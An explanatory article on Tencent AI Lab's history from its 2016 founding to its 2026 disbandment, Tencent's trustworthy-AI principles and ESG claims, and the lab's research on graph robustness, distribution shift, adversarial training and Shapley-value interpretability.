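# Tencent AI Lab and its research on trustworthy AI

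## What was Tencent AI Lab, who ran it, and how did it end?

Tencent AI Lab was the central artificial intelligence research laboratory of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging services WeChat and QQ. Tencent set it up in Shenzhen in April 2016 and disbanded it in March 2026. Its researchers worked on vision, speech, language and machine learning, and later also on medicine and biology. One of their best-known systems, Juewu, learned to play the team battle game Honor of Kings better than human professionals, according to The Heart of Machines' report on the closure, *Tencent AI Lab revoked, some personnel merged into mixed elements* (2026).

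The lab also contributed to Tencent's long-standing claim that its AI is trustworthy. Tencent has published AI principles and cited research to support the claim, and the lab had a Trustworthy AI Technology Center. Readers need a few terms to follow that research. Trustworthy AI means AI that is reliable, explainable, fair and respectful of privacy, as well as accurate. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are noisy, deliberately altered or unlike its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans may do worse on another's. Interpretability, which Tencent's documents mostly call "explainable AI", is how far people can understand why a model gave a particular output. A graph neural network is a model that learns from things and the links between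 them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. AI for science is the use of AI on scientific problems such as drug discovery and cell biology.

Tencent had other AI groups whose work is easy to mistake for the lab's. Shen (2019) listed two of them: WeChat AI, which built voice-to-text and chatbot tools inside the WeChat division, and Youtu Lab, a computer vision group dating from 2012. Tencent AI Lab belonged to a different division, the Technology and Engineering Group. Tencent later announced Robotics X, a separate robotics laboratory that shared a director with the AI lab for some years. Tencent Research Institute does social science and policy research, and its staff wrote much of the company's material on AI ethics.

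### The founding

Tencent began preparing for the lab in 2015, according to Synced's *Interview with Tencent AI Lab* (2017). Zhao's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab* credits Yao Xing, a Tencent vice president, with initiating it in April 2016, and The Heart of Machines also names him as the person who led its establishment. Yao Shunyu, the scientist who took over some of the lab's staff ten years later, is a different person.

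At first Tencent said nothing publicly about the lab. On 23 March 2017 it held the lab's first academic conference, in Shenzhen, and announced Zhang Tong as director. Zhang, a machine learning specialist, had run the Big Data Lab at Baidu, a rival Chinese internet company. He had also worked at IBM and Yahoo and taught at Rutgers University in New Jersey. When Tencent announced his appointment, the lab was eleven months old and had more than 50 scientists and 200 engineers, so summaries that say it was founded under him get the order wrong.

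Reports differ on when Zhang started. Synced's *Tencent AI Lab Director Leaves* (2019) dates his appointment as executive director to 23 February 2017, and Shen also wrote that he joined in February. Gao (2017) dated the appointment to 23 March in *Tencent sets up AI research lab in Seattle*. The March date is safer for the appointment because it comes from reports written within weeks of the event, though Zhang may well have started work before Tencent announced him.

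SCMP's *Tencent names Zhang Tong head of its artificial intelligence lab* reported that the lab's engineers had backgrounds in product development and were responsible for applying the scientists' results to Tencent's games, social networks, content services and online tools. Yao Xing told Synced that this arrangement was like combining Facebook's research group, FAIR, with its applied group, AML, and that he thought it better than keeping the two separate. By early 2018 the lab had grown to 70 scientists and 300 engineers, according to Asian Scientist's *An AI On The Prize* (2018). Company executives said the lab worked without KPIs, the numerical performance targets common in Chinese technology firms.

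The lab's four research areas, which changed little over the decade, were machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing (the handling of ordinary written and spoken language by computers). Tencent also named four fields of application, which changed with its business. When Tencent (2017) announced a second site in Seattle, it listed these as content, social, online games and cloud services, and said that more than a hundred of its products already used the lab's technology. Yao Xing listed "AI tools" instead of cloud services. By the time the lab closed, The Heart of Machines listed the fields as games, digital humans, content and social AI.

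The lab's slogan was "Make AI Everywhere", which Tencent described in 2017 as a vision "for the benefit of people in all aspects of life". Tencent's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes products and services that make AI's benefits "accessible to everyone, everywhere". "We want to take AI everywhere," Zhang said in Shanghai Daily's *Tencent aims to ‘take AI everywhere’*, mentioning academic research, facial recognition, healthcare and machine translation. These explanations are about how many people and industries Tencent's AI would reach, not how reliable it would be, so the slogan was not an early promise of trustworthy AI.

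The founders talked about understanding AI as a problem for theorists. In the 2017 interview, Synced raised the complaint that research on deep neural networks amounts to work inside a black box. Zhang replied that the gap between theory and practice was no reason for practitioners to stop, and he expected theory to catch up, as it had with earlier and simpler models. Yao Xing was more worried. He said that deep learning relied mostly on heuristics and experience, and that closing the theory gap was one of the lab's missions and an important reason for Zhang's move there. This goal is close to interpretability but not the same, because a theory of why deep learning works in general would not necessarily explain why a model misread a particular medical scan.

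### The directors

On 2 May 2017, Tencent formally announced its Seattle laboratory and the appointment of Yu Dong to run it and serve as Zhang's deputy. Yu came from Microsoft, where he had been among the first researchers to apply deep learning to speech recognition, and in Seattle he was to focus on speech and language. Fortune's *Chinese Social Media Giant Tencent Steps Up Its A.I. Push* (2017) reported a planned team of around 20.

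Zhang Tong left after less than two years, effective 31 December 2018, according to Synced. In early January, a Tencent spokesperson confirmed to Shen that he was returning to academia. The company did not name a successor. Li (2019) reported in *Former Tencent AI Chief to Head New Sinovation-Backed Hong Kong Lab* that by March 2019 he was on the faculty of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He was also to lead a new laboratory on computer perception and intelligent control, which the university was building with Sinovation Ventures, the investment firm of former Google China head Kai-fu Lee. He was to join Sinovation as a research partner as well.

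The next director was Zhang Zhengyou, a computer vision researcher known for a camera calibration method that engineers now use worldwide. He had spent 20 years at Microsoft and joined Tencent in 2018, around the time Yao Xing announced Robotics X. It is unclear exactly when he also took over the AI lab, but he was running both labs by the time Tencent Tech published *Tencent's First T17 Scientist*, an undated company post from 2020 or later about his promotion to the highest rank on Tencent's technical ladder. Most of the achievements in that post are applied, including a walking robot, virtual humans, facial recognition and a system for growing crops.

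In June 2024 Tencent reorganized and put Jiang Jie, one of its vice presidents, in charge of the AI lab. Zhang Zhengyou kept Robotics X. The Heart of Machines is the only source for the date of this handover and for the report that Yu Dong, deputy since 2017, resigned at the end of 2025. Another account of his career dates his departure to 2026. He has since become a vice president for AI at Capital One, an American bank.

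### The closure

On 20 March 2026 Tencent told its staff in an internal notice that it was disbanding the lab. It would keep only the lab's center for collaboration between industry and universities, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). Some staff would move to the team that builds Hunyuan, Tencent's family of large AI models, and work under Yao Shunyu. The head of the multimodal department, which worked on models that handle images and sound as well as text, would report to Lu Shan, president of the Technology and Engineering Group. Jiang Jie lost the directorship but kept his other posts. GMT8 Press' *Tencent revokes AI Lab* (2026) noted the next day that Tencent had made no public comment.

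Yao Shunyu, then 27, had worked at OpenAI before Tencent made him its chief AI scientist, reporting directly to the company's president. From December 2025 he also ran the large language model department, where much of the lab's research staff moved. Caixin Global wrote that "some personnel" had gone there, while KrASIA (2026) reported in July that the lab's core research and development staff had. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither includes a number, and there is no published figure for how many people the lab still employed in its last months.

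The lab had already been contributing to Hunyuan for some time. In *谷歌诺奖团队解散，大厂AI研究体系为何集体进入大洗牌？*, an article on the decline of research institutes at large technology companies, 覃 (2026) describes early Hunyuan as more of a joint project between departments than a team, with the lab, the machine learning platform and the big data group each supplying a part. 覃 explains the closure by arguing that this arrangement suited an older kind of AI. A researcher in a corporate institute would find a new technique and publish it, and the technique then went through patents, experimental code and engineering before it reached a product, for which the researcher was not responsible. With large models, the model is itself becoming the product. Data, training methods and evaluation all have to change together, and a separate institute slows this down. An AI industry source told 覃 that research was still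 valuable, but that research and engineering now had to be one activity.

This is a journalist's reading, since Tencent gave no reasons publicly, but it fits what other companies did. Alibaba's DAMO Academy has few scientists left, and Google DeepMind has disbanded the dedicated team for AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning program for predicting protein structures. The explanation seems at odds with what Yao Xing said in 2017, when he presented the lab's combination of research and application as its advantage. Either the two were less closely combined than he described or, as seems more likely, researchers worked with the engineers of many separate products, which is of limited use to a company that wants to concentrate its people and computers on one family of models. Yao Shunyu has pushed for that concentration since he arrived, according to KrASIA.

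Four months later, on 23 July 2026, Tencent reorganized again, merging Hunyuan's multimodal and large language model departments into a single Foundation Model Department under Yao Shunyu. Tencent had set up both departments only in the first half of 2025, according to 黄's *腾讯再调内部AI架构* (2026). The merger put Yao in charge of all the company's basic work on text, image, video, speech and 3D models. Caixin Global's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) linked the move to growing competition in multimodal AI, where Tencent had not yet stood out. Any of the lab's former researchers who had stayed were thus in their second new department by the summer.

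Also in July, Tencent released Hy3, the first major Hunyuan model since Yao Shunyu joined, and put it into products including its chatbot Yuanbao. The department now responsible for Tencent's main models did not exist while the lab did, and findings in the lab's papers about a model it built in, say, 2020 can't be assumed to apply to Hy3.

### The trustworthy-AI and life-science groups

Nothing is publicly known about what happened to the Trustworthy AI Technology Center. The press reports on the March notice do not mention it. Its members may have gone to Hunyuan with the other researchers, gone to the collaboration center, or left the company. The Trustworthy AI center may also have stopped working as a unit before the lab closed.

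There is slightly more evidence about the lab's life sciences work, which had included medical imaging and predicting the structure of proteins. On 26 November 2026, eight months after the closure, Tencent announced that its "Life Sciences Laboratory" was the lead institution on a paper published in *Nature* the day before, as IT之家's *腾讯用AI挑战药物研发领域前沿难题，成果登Nature* (2026) reported. The paper is about using AI to design peptides, short chains of amino acids, that act on two drug targets at once. So Tencent still does AI for science, but it is not confirmed that this laboratory is the AI lab's old group. If Tencent really kept only the collaboration center in March, the life scientists had either moved out of the lab before that or regrouped afterwards.

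## What did Tencent claim about trustworthy AI, and what part did the lab play?

Most of Tencent's public statements about trustworthy AI came from its management and from Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy research body. Tencent AI Lab's clearest contributions date from early 2022, when it helped write a report on explainable AI and run a forum on trustworthy AI.

Tencent put forward its earliest principles, the "Six Principles of AI", in early 2017 at a seminar with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences: freedom, justice, well-being, ethics, safety and responsibility. It recalled them in its annual environmental, social and governance (ESG) report for 2021. Almost any technology company could agree to principles this general, and apart from safety they have little to do with how well a model works.

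Tencent's chairman and chief executive, Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, and Tencent used these principles for years. According to Tencent Research Institute, its dean, Jason Si, named them ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared them to Noah's Ark. The principles date from May 2019 at the latest, when the World Economic Forum published an article that Tencent later referred readers to for an explanation.

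Tencent also published a report in 2019 on technology ethics and trust in digital society. Tencent Research Institute's slides from the following spring, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), cover the same theme under three headings: trust in technology, individual happiness and a sustainable society. ARCC belongs under trust in technology. Only the institute's name appears on the slides, so they do not show whether the lab co-wrote the 2019 report.

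### What the ARCC principles ask for

"Available" has a broader meaning here than it usually does in English, covering both that as many people as possible should be able to use AI and that AI should respect human dignity, rights and cultural diversity. The institute also included fairness under this heading. It said that training data should be accurate, complete, unbiased and representative, and that developers should take technical measures to find and remove bias. It suggested methods including audits, impact assessments and ethical review.

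The institute put robustness under its "reliable" principle. It said AI systems should withstand cyberattacks and guard against unintended consequences, and developers should test them rigorously enough to support "reasonable expectations of performance". It set no error rate or test that a system would have to pass. The principle also covers privacy and security, which the institute divided into digital, physical and social security. Its website calls the third kind "political security", which in Chinese policy usually means the security of the state and its political system.

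Tencent made its boldest promise under "Comprehensible". In the slides, it is "committed to solve the 'black-box' problem of AI" and to achieve models that people can understand. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings nobody can follow. Synced had raised the same complaint with the lab's founders in 2017. Tencent Research Institute then limited the promise. It said that how much information people receive should depend on their technical knowledge, and on intellectual property, privacy and safety. Tencent should explain decisions that AI makes or assists "where appropriate", without having to disclose the complete algorithm. People should also be able to challenge those decisions and get a remedy for harm.

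These limits are reasonable, since a patient who wants to know why software flagged a scan has little use for its source code. But they also allow Tencent to satisfy much of the principle with a plain account of a decision, even if its own researchers don't understand the model that made it. The version on the institute's website is more cautious. It promotes transparency and audits as a way to achieve explainable systems but doesn't commit to solving the black-box problem. That page is undated, so it is unclear whether the institute strengthened or weakened the promise over time.

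"Controllable" means that humans keep effective control of AI and take responsibility for it. The benefits of a system should substantially outweigh its risks, and developers should define where it may be used. As a precaution, the institute added that any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence should serve the interests of humanity.

The lab appears in the slides only in a list of Tencent's laboratories, with staff numbers unchanged from early 2018. The institute did not assign any laboratory a role in carrying out the principles. The only technique the institute named was federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

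### The Explainable AI Development Report

The lab's role is much clearer in the *Explainable AI Development Report 2022*, which Tencent described as the first of its kind in China. Tencent credited the report to an interdisciplinary team from Tencent AI Lab, Jarvis Lab (a medical AI laboratory), Youtu Lab and Tencent Research Institute, but did not specify who wrote what.

Tencent released the report at a forum on transparent and explainable AI during its Tech for Good Innovation Week. The ESG report for 2021 dates the release to January 2021, which must be a misprint, because Tencent Research Institute's website lists the released report under 21 January 2022 and its title includes 2022.

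The report discusses the concept of explainable AI, the rules governments were making for it, and how companies were using it, and ends with suggestions for the field. The ESG report argues that explanations make it easier to hold someone responsible for what a system does, and that they give users more confidence in it, which helps determine how widely people will adopt AI. This argument is commercial as well as ethical. Tencent also printed praise from Zhu Jing, dean of humanities at Xiamen University, who called the report ground-breaking for China, but an endorsement a company chooses for its own publication is weak evidence.

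Tencent gave two examples of its own practice. The first is Youtu Lab's face recognition, which produces two extra numbers: a quality score for the photograph, so that the system can screen out images too poor to use, and a confidence value. A conventional system turns each face into a fixed list of numbers and compares the lists, whereas Youtu's represents facial features as a probability distribution. A blurrier photograph should give a wider distribution, so the operator knows to trust the match less. Both numbers are useful for reliability, but they don't explain why the system decided that two photographs showed the same person.

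The other example is the documentation for Tencent Miying's software for sorting and evaluating CT scans for pneumonia. Tencent said the documentation set out who was qualified to use the software, how it worked, and the source, quantity and distribution of the training and test data. This information is relevant to distribution shift, because a hospital can compare its own patients with those in the training data and judge whether the software is likely to work there. But the documentation describes the product as a whole, so a doctor who disagreed with the software's result for one scan would need a different kind of explanation.

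Tencent based its claim to practise explainable AI on confidence scores and documentation. It did not attribute either example to Tencent AI Lab or cite a research paper to support it. The lab co-authored the report but supplied none of the product evidence.

### The March 2022 forum and the Trustworthy AI Technology Center

Six weeks later, on 3 March 2022, lab researchers publicly presented Tencent's work on trustworthy AI at a two-hour online forum. Jiqizhixin (2022), a Chinese AI news site, published the programme in advance. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the China Society of Image and Graphics hosted the forum, and Tencent AI Lab and Tencent Research Institute organized it.

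An outside speaker, Cui Peng of Tsinghua University, gave the main lecture. He spoke on stable learning, an approach to distribution shift. A model picks up any statistical pattern that helps it predict its training data, and some of those patterns vanish when the data changes. For example, it might learn to associate a certain scanner with disease only because the hospital that uses it sees sicker patients. Stable learning uses methods from causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to find relationships that should hold in other data. Cui had published the work in a *Nature* group journal.

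The next session covered Tencent's own results. Bian Yatao, a senior researcher at the lab, chaired it, and the speakers were Wu Bingzhe, also from the lab, and Wang Huanchao of Tencent Research Institute. The programme includes a full abstract of Cui's lecture but lists the Tencent talks without titles, so it does not show which findings they presented. A round table followed on the value of trustworthy AI, the legal requirements for explainable AI, and how to achieve interpretability and fairness. Yao Jianhua, the lab's chief scientist for AI in healthcare, took part with Cui and Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University.

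The announcement also included a job notice from the lab's Trustworthy AI Technology Center, which was hiring permanent staff and research interns in areas including fairness, interpretability and robust optimization. Robust optimization trains a model to reduce its worst error across a range of altered inputs or shifted data, instead of its average error on the training data as in ordinary training. This often lowers average accuracy.

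These areas fit ARCC closely, since fairness belongs to "available", interpretability to "comprehensible" and robust optimization to "reliable". On paper, then, the center was set up to do research that the principles required. The notice gives no founding date, head or staff size. Bian and Wu may well have belonged to the center, but the programme lists them only as senior researchers at the lab.

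### The ESG reports from 2021 to 2024

Tencent's terms changed almost every year. The relevant pages for 2021 were titled "AI for Good" and included three headings on explainable AI. For 2022, Tencent wrote about "Artificial Intelligence Governance". Its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2023* has a chapter called "Promote Responsible AI", and the 2024 report covers "AI Safety Governance". ARCC remained throughout, usually as the "Four Principles", but explainable AI had no headings of its own after 2021. The table covers the AI pages of each report and, for 2021, the research pages too.

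| Year covered | Robustness, interpretability and security work | Science and medical work | Role of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Face-recognition scores; detection of faked faces | Pneumonia scan software; search for pulsars | Co-author of the explainable AI report; more than 780 papers |
| 2022 | AI data security policy, with access limits and regular security assessments | Surgical navigation; pathology slides; blood cell analysis; search for pulsars | Surgical navigation and pathology slides |
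| 2023 | Defence against adversarial attacks; hidden toxic content; extraction of private training data | None | Research on "dependability of fundamental models" and risk management |
| 2024 | Attack and defence drills; hidden harmful content; anonymized training data | None | Research on "trustworthiness of basic models" and risk governance |

Only one entry in the table, the 2022 item on pathology slides, leads to an identifiable paper by the lab. The AI conference AAAI accepted the paper for 2023, and the lab released its code. Tencent said the work made diagnosis faster with similar performance. It also claimed that the surgical navigation system, a joint project with Peking Union Medical College Hospital, increased "surgical reliability", meaning that it helped surgeons find their way during an operation. Tencent listed both projects under a heading about AI's social value, as products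 of responsible AI practices, and did not present either as research on robustness or interpretability.

For 2023 and 2024, Tencent connected the lab with trust in only one sentence each year. The two sentences are so alike that they look like separate translations of one Chinese original. In both, Tencent said the lab was trying to make AI systems more reliable and secure by studying how far people can depend on foundation models, the large general models on which companies build many products. Tencent gave no method, finding or paper. It listed other topics separately and attributed them to the company as a whole. One was adversarial defence, which protects a model against inputs designed to mislead it.

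Tencent was more specific about governance. By 2023 an AI Technology Committee was reviewing projects across the company, and staff were testing new attack techniques on Hunyuan. In 2024, more than 1,000 employees took part in security assessments covering content, privacy and models. That December Tencent signed the AI Safety Commitment, a Chinese industry alliance's pledge to set up security teams, assess safety, protect data and increase transparency. Tencent also said that it tested models' resistance to attack and worked to reduce their biases. None of these measures visibly depended on the lab's research.

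Tencent's public work on large models had also moved to other groups. In November 2023 the Hunyuan team and Zhuque Lab, a Tencent security laboratory, launched a security test for language models with Tsinghua University and OWASP China, part of a software security organization. In January 2024 Zhuque Lab, Tencent Research Institute and other partners published a report on the security and ethics of large models. Tencent did not name Tencent AI Lab among the report's authors, though the credits for the explainable AI report two years earlier had listed the lab first.

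### The Responsible AI Principles

Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* came out on 9 April 2026, 20 days after the company disbanded the lab. In its summary of the year, Tencent said that it had "formalised" its commitment to Responsible AI principles. The current version, which Tencent publishes on its website, has five points:

1. AI should always serve humanity.
2. Tencent will keep improving its management of risks, including those to privacy, data security and algorithmic fairness, and the risk of misuse.
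3. It has a system for finding and handling risks during research, deployment and operation, with safety "red lines".
4. It tells users what its AI can and cannot do, and provides clear explanations or labels.
5. It works with others on technical standards and responsible use.

The text does not mention ARCC, the lab or any research, but it keeps parts of the older principles, including fairness, and its red lines resemble "controllable". The largest change is to "comprehensible". In 2020 the institute wrote of solving the black-box problem and making models explainable. In the new principles, Tencent promises explanations that help users form reasonable expectations of a product, which it could provide without any progress in interpretability. The new principles also omit the right to challenge an AI decision and the remedy for people harmed by one. But the new promises are easier to keep,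 and an outsider can check whether a chatbot labels its output or warns of its limits.

### Outside assessments

In September 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave Tencent's Hunyuan a "Trustworthy AI Assessment Certificate". Tencent described this as an assessment of compliance with standards for the service platform, model development and model capability, which is narrower than the name suggests. In December 2023 Hunyuan also passed a national test for large language models, which covered security as well as general ability.

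In May 2024 China's Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection Centre certified the security of Hunyuan's design and development. That December Tencent received a qualification for "AI Security, Trustworthiness and Responsibility" from the World Digital Technology Academy and the Cloud Security Alliance Greater China. The academy was not fully independent of Tencent, which had helped it write two standards for testing the security of generative AI in April. More recently Tencent Cloud obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. The standard does not measure whether a particular model is accurate or explainable.

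Investors have mostly asked about privacy. Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023) describes the investment manager's talks with Tencent, which began in January 2019 when it asked the company to report on AI ethics. The case study is weak independent evidence, because Tencent checked the text before publication and it repeats the wrong year for the explainable AI report. But it does record that Tencent had a low score from Ranking Digital Rights, an organization that compares technology companies' respect for users' rights. It also records an allegation by Sustainalytics, a ratings firm, that Tencent had breached a human rights principle of the UN Global Compact through its content moderation and its sharing of user data with the Chinese government. Federated Hermes raised both matters with Tencent in May 2023, three months before Tencent joined the Compact.

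Sustainalytics later lowered Tencent's overall risk rating from medium to low, citing the company's work on privacy and data protection. In its comment on the case study, Tencent said that it held itself to the highest standards in those areas and had had a privacy compliance team since 2014. It had given Federated Hermes examples of ethical uses of AI, such as medical services, but declined to provide a full list because it thought that would be burdensome.

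## What did the lab's work on robustness and interpretability find?

Tencent AI Lab published methods for making graph neural networks, image classifiers and language models more reliable, and for explaining individual predictions. The methods usually beat earlier ones in their authors' tests, but the gains were often small on realistic data, and some depended on conditions that a user could not easily check.

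### A survey of trustworthy graph learning

*A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reviews existing methods and contains no new experiments. Its lead author, Wu Bingzhe, had spoken at the lab's trustworthy AI forum less than three months earlier. Eight of the 20 authors worked at the lab, and Cui Peng, the forum's main lecturer, was also a co-author.

The AI pages of Tencent's ESG reports for 2021 to 2024 do not cite the survey or the lab's papers on adversarial training, distribution shift, Shapley values or language-model safety.

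Wu and colleagues assumed accuracy was required and reviewed three further dimensions: reliability, explainability and privacy protection. They listed three threats to reliability: distribution shift, adversarial attacks and inherent noise, which means errors in a graph's links, node attributes or labels. All three are harder to handle in graphs because a graph neural network passes information between linked nodes, so an error at one node can spread to its neighbours.

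To handle noisy data, researchers can train a model to ignore irrelevant links, correct doubtful labels, or drop links at random during training so the model doesn't depend on any single link. To handle distribution shift, they can look for features whose relation to the answer stays the same across datasets, or train on artificially varied graphs. They can also have the model estimate its uncertainty and reject doubtful predictions, but these estimates need correcting first because graph neural networks tend to be underconfident. One defence against attacks removes links between very dissimilar nodes, which attackers tend to add. Another takes the median of the neighbours' information instead of the mean, so a few planted nodes have less influence.

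The survey divides explanation methods into those applied to a finished model and those built into the model. Some methods for finished models use the model's internal weights, while others use only its inputs and outputs. For a molecule, an explanation is typically the group of atoms that mattered most to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest part whose removal would change the prediction, but Wu and colleagues warned that this part may not explain the original prediction.

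Under privacy, they covered federated learning and attacks that reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training set. They mentioned WeChat as an example of a service that stores social connections, but did not report that WeChat used any of the methods.

They acknowledged that the field had no theory for predicting how well a graph model would do on shifted data. They added that most methods dealt with one threat at a time, though several may occur together, and that researchers had tested attacks mainly on small graphs. Nobody had designed a method for cleaning up wrong node attributes. Accuracy alone could also hide large differences between groups of people, and explanations of medical predictions still did not match clinicians' knowledge well.

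### Deliberately altered inputs

The usual defence against altered inputs is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the most damaging changes they can find. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, give the objective, which they credit to earlier work by Madry and colleagues:

min over w of E[ max over δ in Ω of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and w the model's weights. The set Ω contains the allowed changes δ, such as small adjustments to each pixel, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner part finds the change that increases the loss most for each example, and the outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these losses. E, the expected value, denotes that average.

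A model with two features can show how a small change to the input flips an answer. Suppose its weights are 3 and −2, and it answers "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.6), the score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 lowers the first and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.7). The score is now 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the answer changes to "no". With weights of 1 and −0.5, the same attack would only reduce the score from 0.2 to 0.05, and the answer would stay "yes". Adversarial training is a way to find weights that resist such attacks and still classify the other examples correctly.

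Developers have to choose how strong an attack to train against. A common recipe used the same settings for every image, with a maximum change of 8 (on the usual 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness) reached in 10 steps of size 2. Jia, who did the work as an intern at the lab, and his co-authors trained a second network to choose the settings for each image. They rewarded it for attacks that left the classifier more robust after one round of training, and for preserving accuracy on unaltered images. They reported better results than earlier methods on three image benchmarks. Their contribution was a better way of finding the worst case for an existing training objective.

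### Distribution shift in graphs

The lab's researchers also worked on unintentional changes in data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called CIGA in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*. Chen was an intern at the lab, Bian Yatao of the lab co-wrote the paper, and the lab partly funded the work.

In Chen and colleagues' toy task, a model must tell whether a graph contains a "house" shape or a cycle. Most houses in the training data appear beside a hexagon, so a model can score well by detecting hexagons and then fail when the pairing changes. The researchers wanted to minimize the model's error in the environment, or data source, where it was highest. This resembles the adversarial objective, with environments in place of small changes to each input.

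One part of CIGA selects a piece of each graph, and the other predicts the label from that piece alone. The selected piece should carry as much information as possible about the label while being independent of the environment. Training data rarely records the environment, so CIGA instead favours pieces that are similar across graphs with the same label and different across graphs with different labels. A second version also checks that the rest of the graph does not predict the label better than the selected piece does.

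Chen and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions, this method finds a model with the smallest worst-case error. Each graph must consist of an invariant part, which has a stable causal relation to the label, and a misleading part that changes with the environment. The hidden causes must be recoverable from the graph, and each training environment must supply the same number of examples. Among graphs with the same label, the invariant part must vary no more than the misleading part.

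They tested CIGA on 16 datasets. The table compares some results for its second version with those for ordinary training and a reference model. The reference model was also trained the ordinary way, but on shuffled data, so there was no shift between its training and test data. The drug scores measure how well a model ranks molecules, with 50 equal to guessing. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

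| Test | Ordinary training | CIGA | Reference without shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, strong shift | 49.6 | 63.4 | 88.7 |
| Coloured digits | 14.0 | 44.9 | 62.1 |
| Drugs, new laboratory tests | 71.8 | 73.2 | 85.6 |
| Drugs, new core structures | 68.9 | 69.7 | 84.7 |
| Drugs, new molecule sizes | 66.7 | 67.8 | 85.8 |

CIGA came first in all five, but its results on the drug benchmark, DrugOOD, are much less impressive than those on artificial data. On DrugOOD, it recovered only about 5 to 10% of the performance lost to the shift.

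A year later, some of the same researchers examined when this kind of learning is possible. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) considered hypothetical graphs with an invariant part that points to the wrong label 20% of the time in every environment, and a misleading part that is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. Anyone who knows which environment each graph came from can see which part is stable. But if the two sets are mixed equally without recording their environments, both parts are wrong 20% of the time, and no algorithm can tell them apart.

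Two further assumptions solve this. The relation between each misleading part and the label must vary somewhere in the training data, and either the invariant part or the misleading part must consistently have the stronger link to the label. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that CIGA worked only when the invariant part had the stronger link, and that people usually don't know whether it does. Their new method, GALA, works whichever part has the stronger link. It first trains an assistant model that readily picks up misleading patterns, then compares the graphs the assistant gets right with those it gets wrong. They reported improvements of up to 30% in tests on 12 datasets.

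Other groups have since used CIGA as a standard comparison, with mixed results. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) includes a test in which models predict a number for each molecule. CIGA's error on shifted data was higher than that of ordinary training in all four settings, for example 0.30 against 0.17 for one shift in core structures. This test is especially hard for CIGA because it compares graphs that share a label, and exact matches are rare when the labels are numbers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a broader difficulty, citing a study of eight graph datasets in which most generalization algorithms did not help. The best results came from combining advanced models with ways of enlarging the training data.

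Newer methods score higher than earlier ones, and the one in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) was best on 15 of 17 datasets. But in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), Qiu, Zou and Wang found that graph models still misclassify examples that are almost identical to their training data. They measured how far an input can move before the prediction changes, which is roughly the model's margin divided by how steeply that margin changes with the input. They found that this distance shrank during training, so a model could keep improving on its training data while becoming more sensitive to small changes in its input.

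### Shapley values and the Variational Index

The lab's work on interpretability included a new way to divide credit for a prediction among the input features. It builds on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and treats the features as players who earn a joint payoff. For feature i among n features, the value is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S + i) − F(S) ]

S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and F(S) is the model's output when it is given only those features. The last bracket is how much feature i changes the output when it is added to S. The weights average this change over all the orders in which the features could be added.

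Suppose a model's output is 0 with no features, 4 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 10 with both. The first feature adds 4 if it is included first and 10 − 2 = 8 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 6. The second adds 2 or 10 − 4 = 6, so its share is 4. The shares sum to 10, and each includes half of the extra 4 that the features produce only together.

In *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games*, Bian, Rong and colleagues (2021) put the Shapley value and the related Banzhaf value into one framework. Five of the six authors worked at the lab. The team gave every set of features a probability that rises with its payoff F(S), in proportion to exp(F(S)/T), where the "temperature" T controls how strongly payoff matters. They then looked for the closest approximation in which each feature is present or absent independently of the others. A feature's probability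 of being present in that approximation determines its importance.

The calculation starts with a guessed probability for each feature and improves the guesses step by step. Taking one step from a probability of 0.5 for every feature gives the Banzhaf value, which weights all sets of features equally. Giving every feature the same starting probability, taking one step, and averaging the results over all such starting probabilities gives the Shapley value. Bian and colleagues continued until the numbers settled, usually after 5 to 10 steps, and called the result the Variational Index.

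In the two-feature example, the index gives scores of about 8 and 6 at a temperature of 1. These sum to 14, not 10, because each feature now gets credit for nearly everything it adds when the other is present. The index keeps some of the Shapley value's properties, such as giving nothing to a feature that never matters, but its scores are no longer shares of the output. The authors argued that not every application needs a fixed total. That is reasonable for ranking features, but without a fixed total the scores are harder to explain to someone who wants to know how much of a decision came from one fact.

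One test used census data on 48,842 adults, with 12 features, and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers removed features in order of importance and tracked the predicted probability, which should fall fastest under a good ranking. The Variational Index usually produced the fastest fall. It also always had the smallest approximation error, but this is weak evidence because the method is designed to minimize that error. The rankings were similar. For one prediction, all three measures put capital loss and relationship first, while marital status came third under two measures and fourth under Shapley. Bian and colleagues said it was hard to call any ranking the best because there was no gold standard. Exact calculation was practical only up to about 25 features, and larger problems needed sampling.

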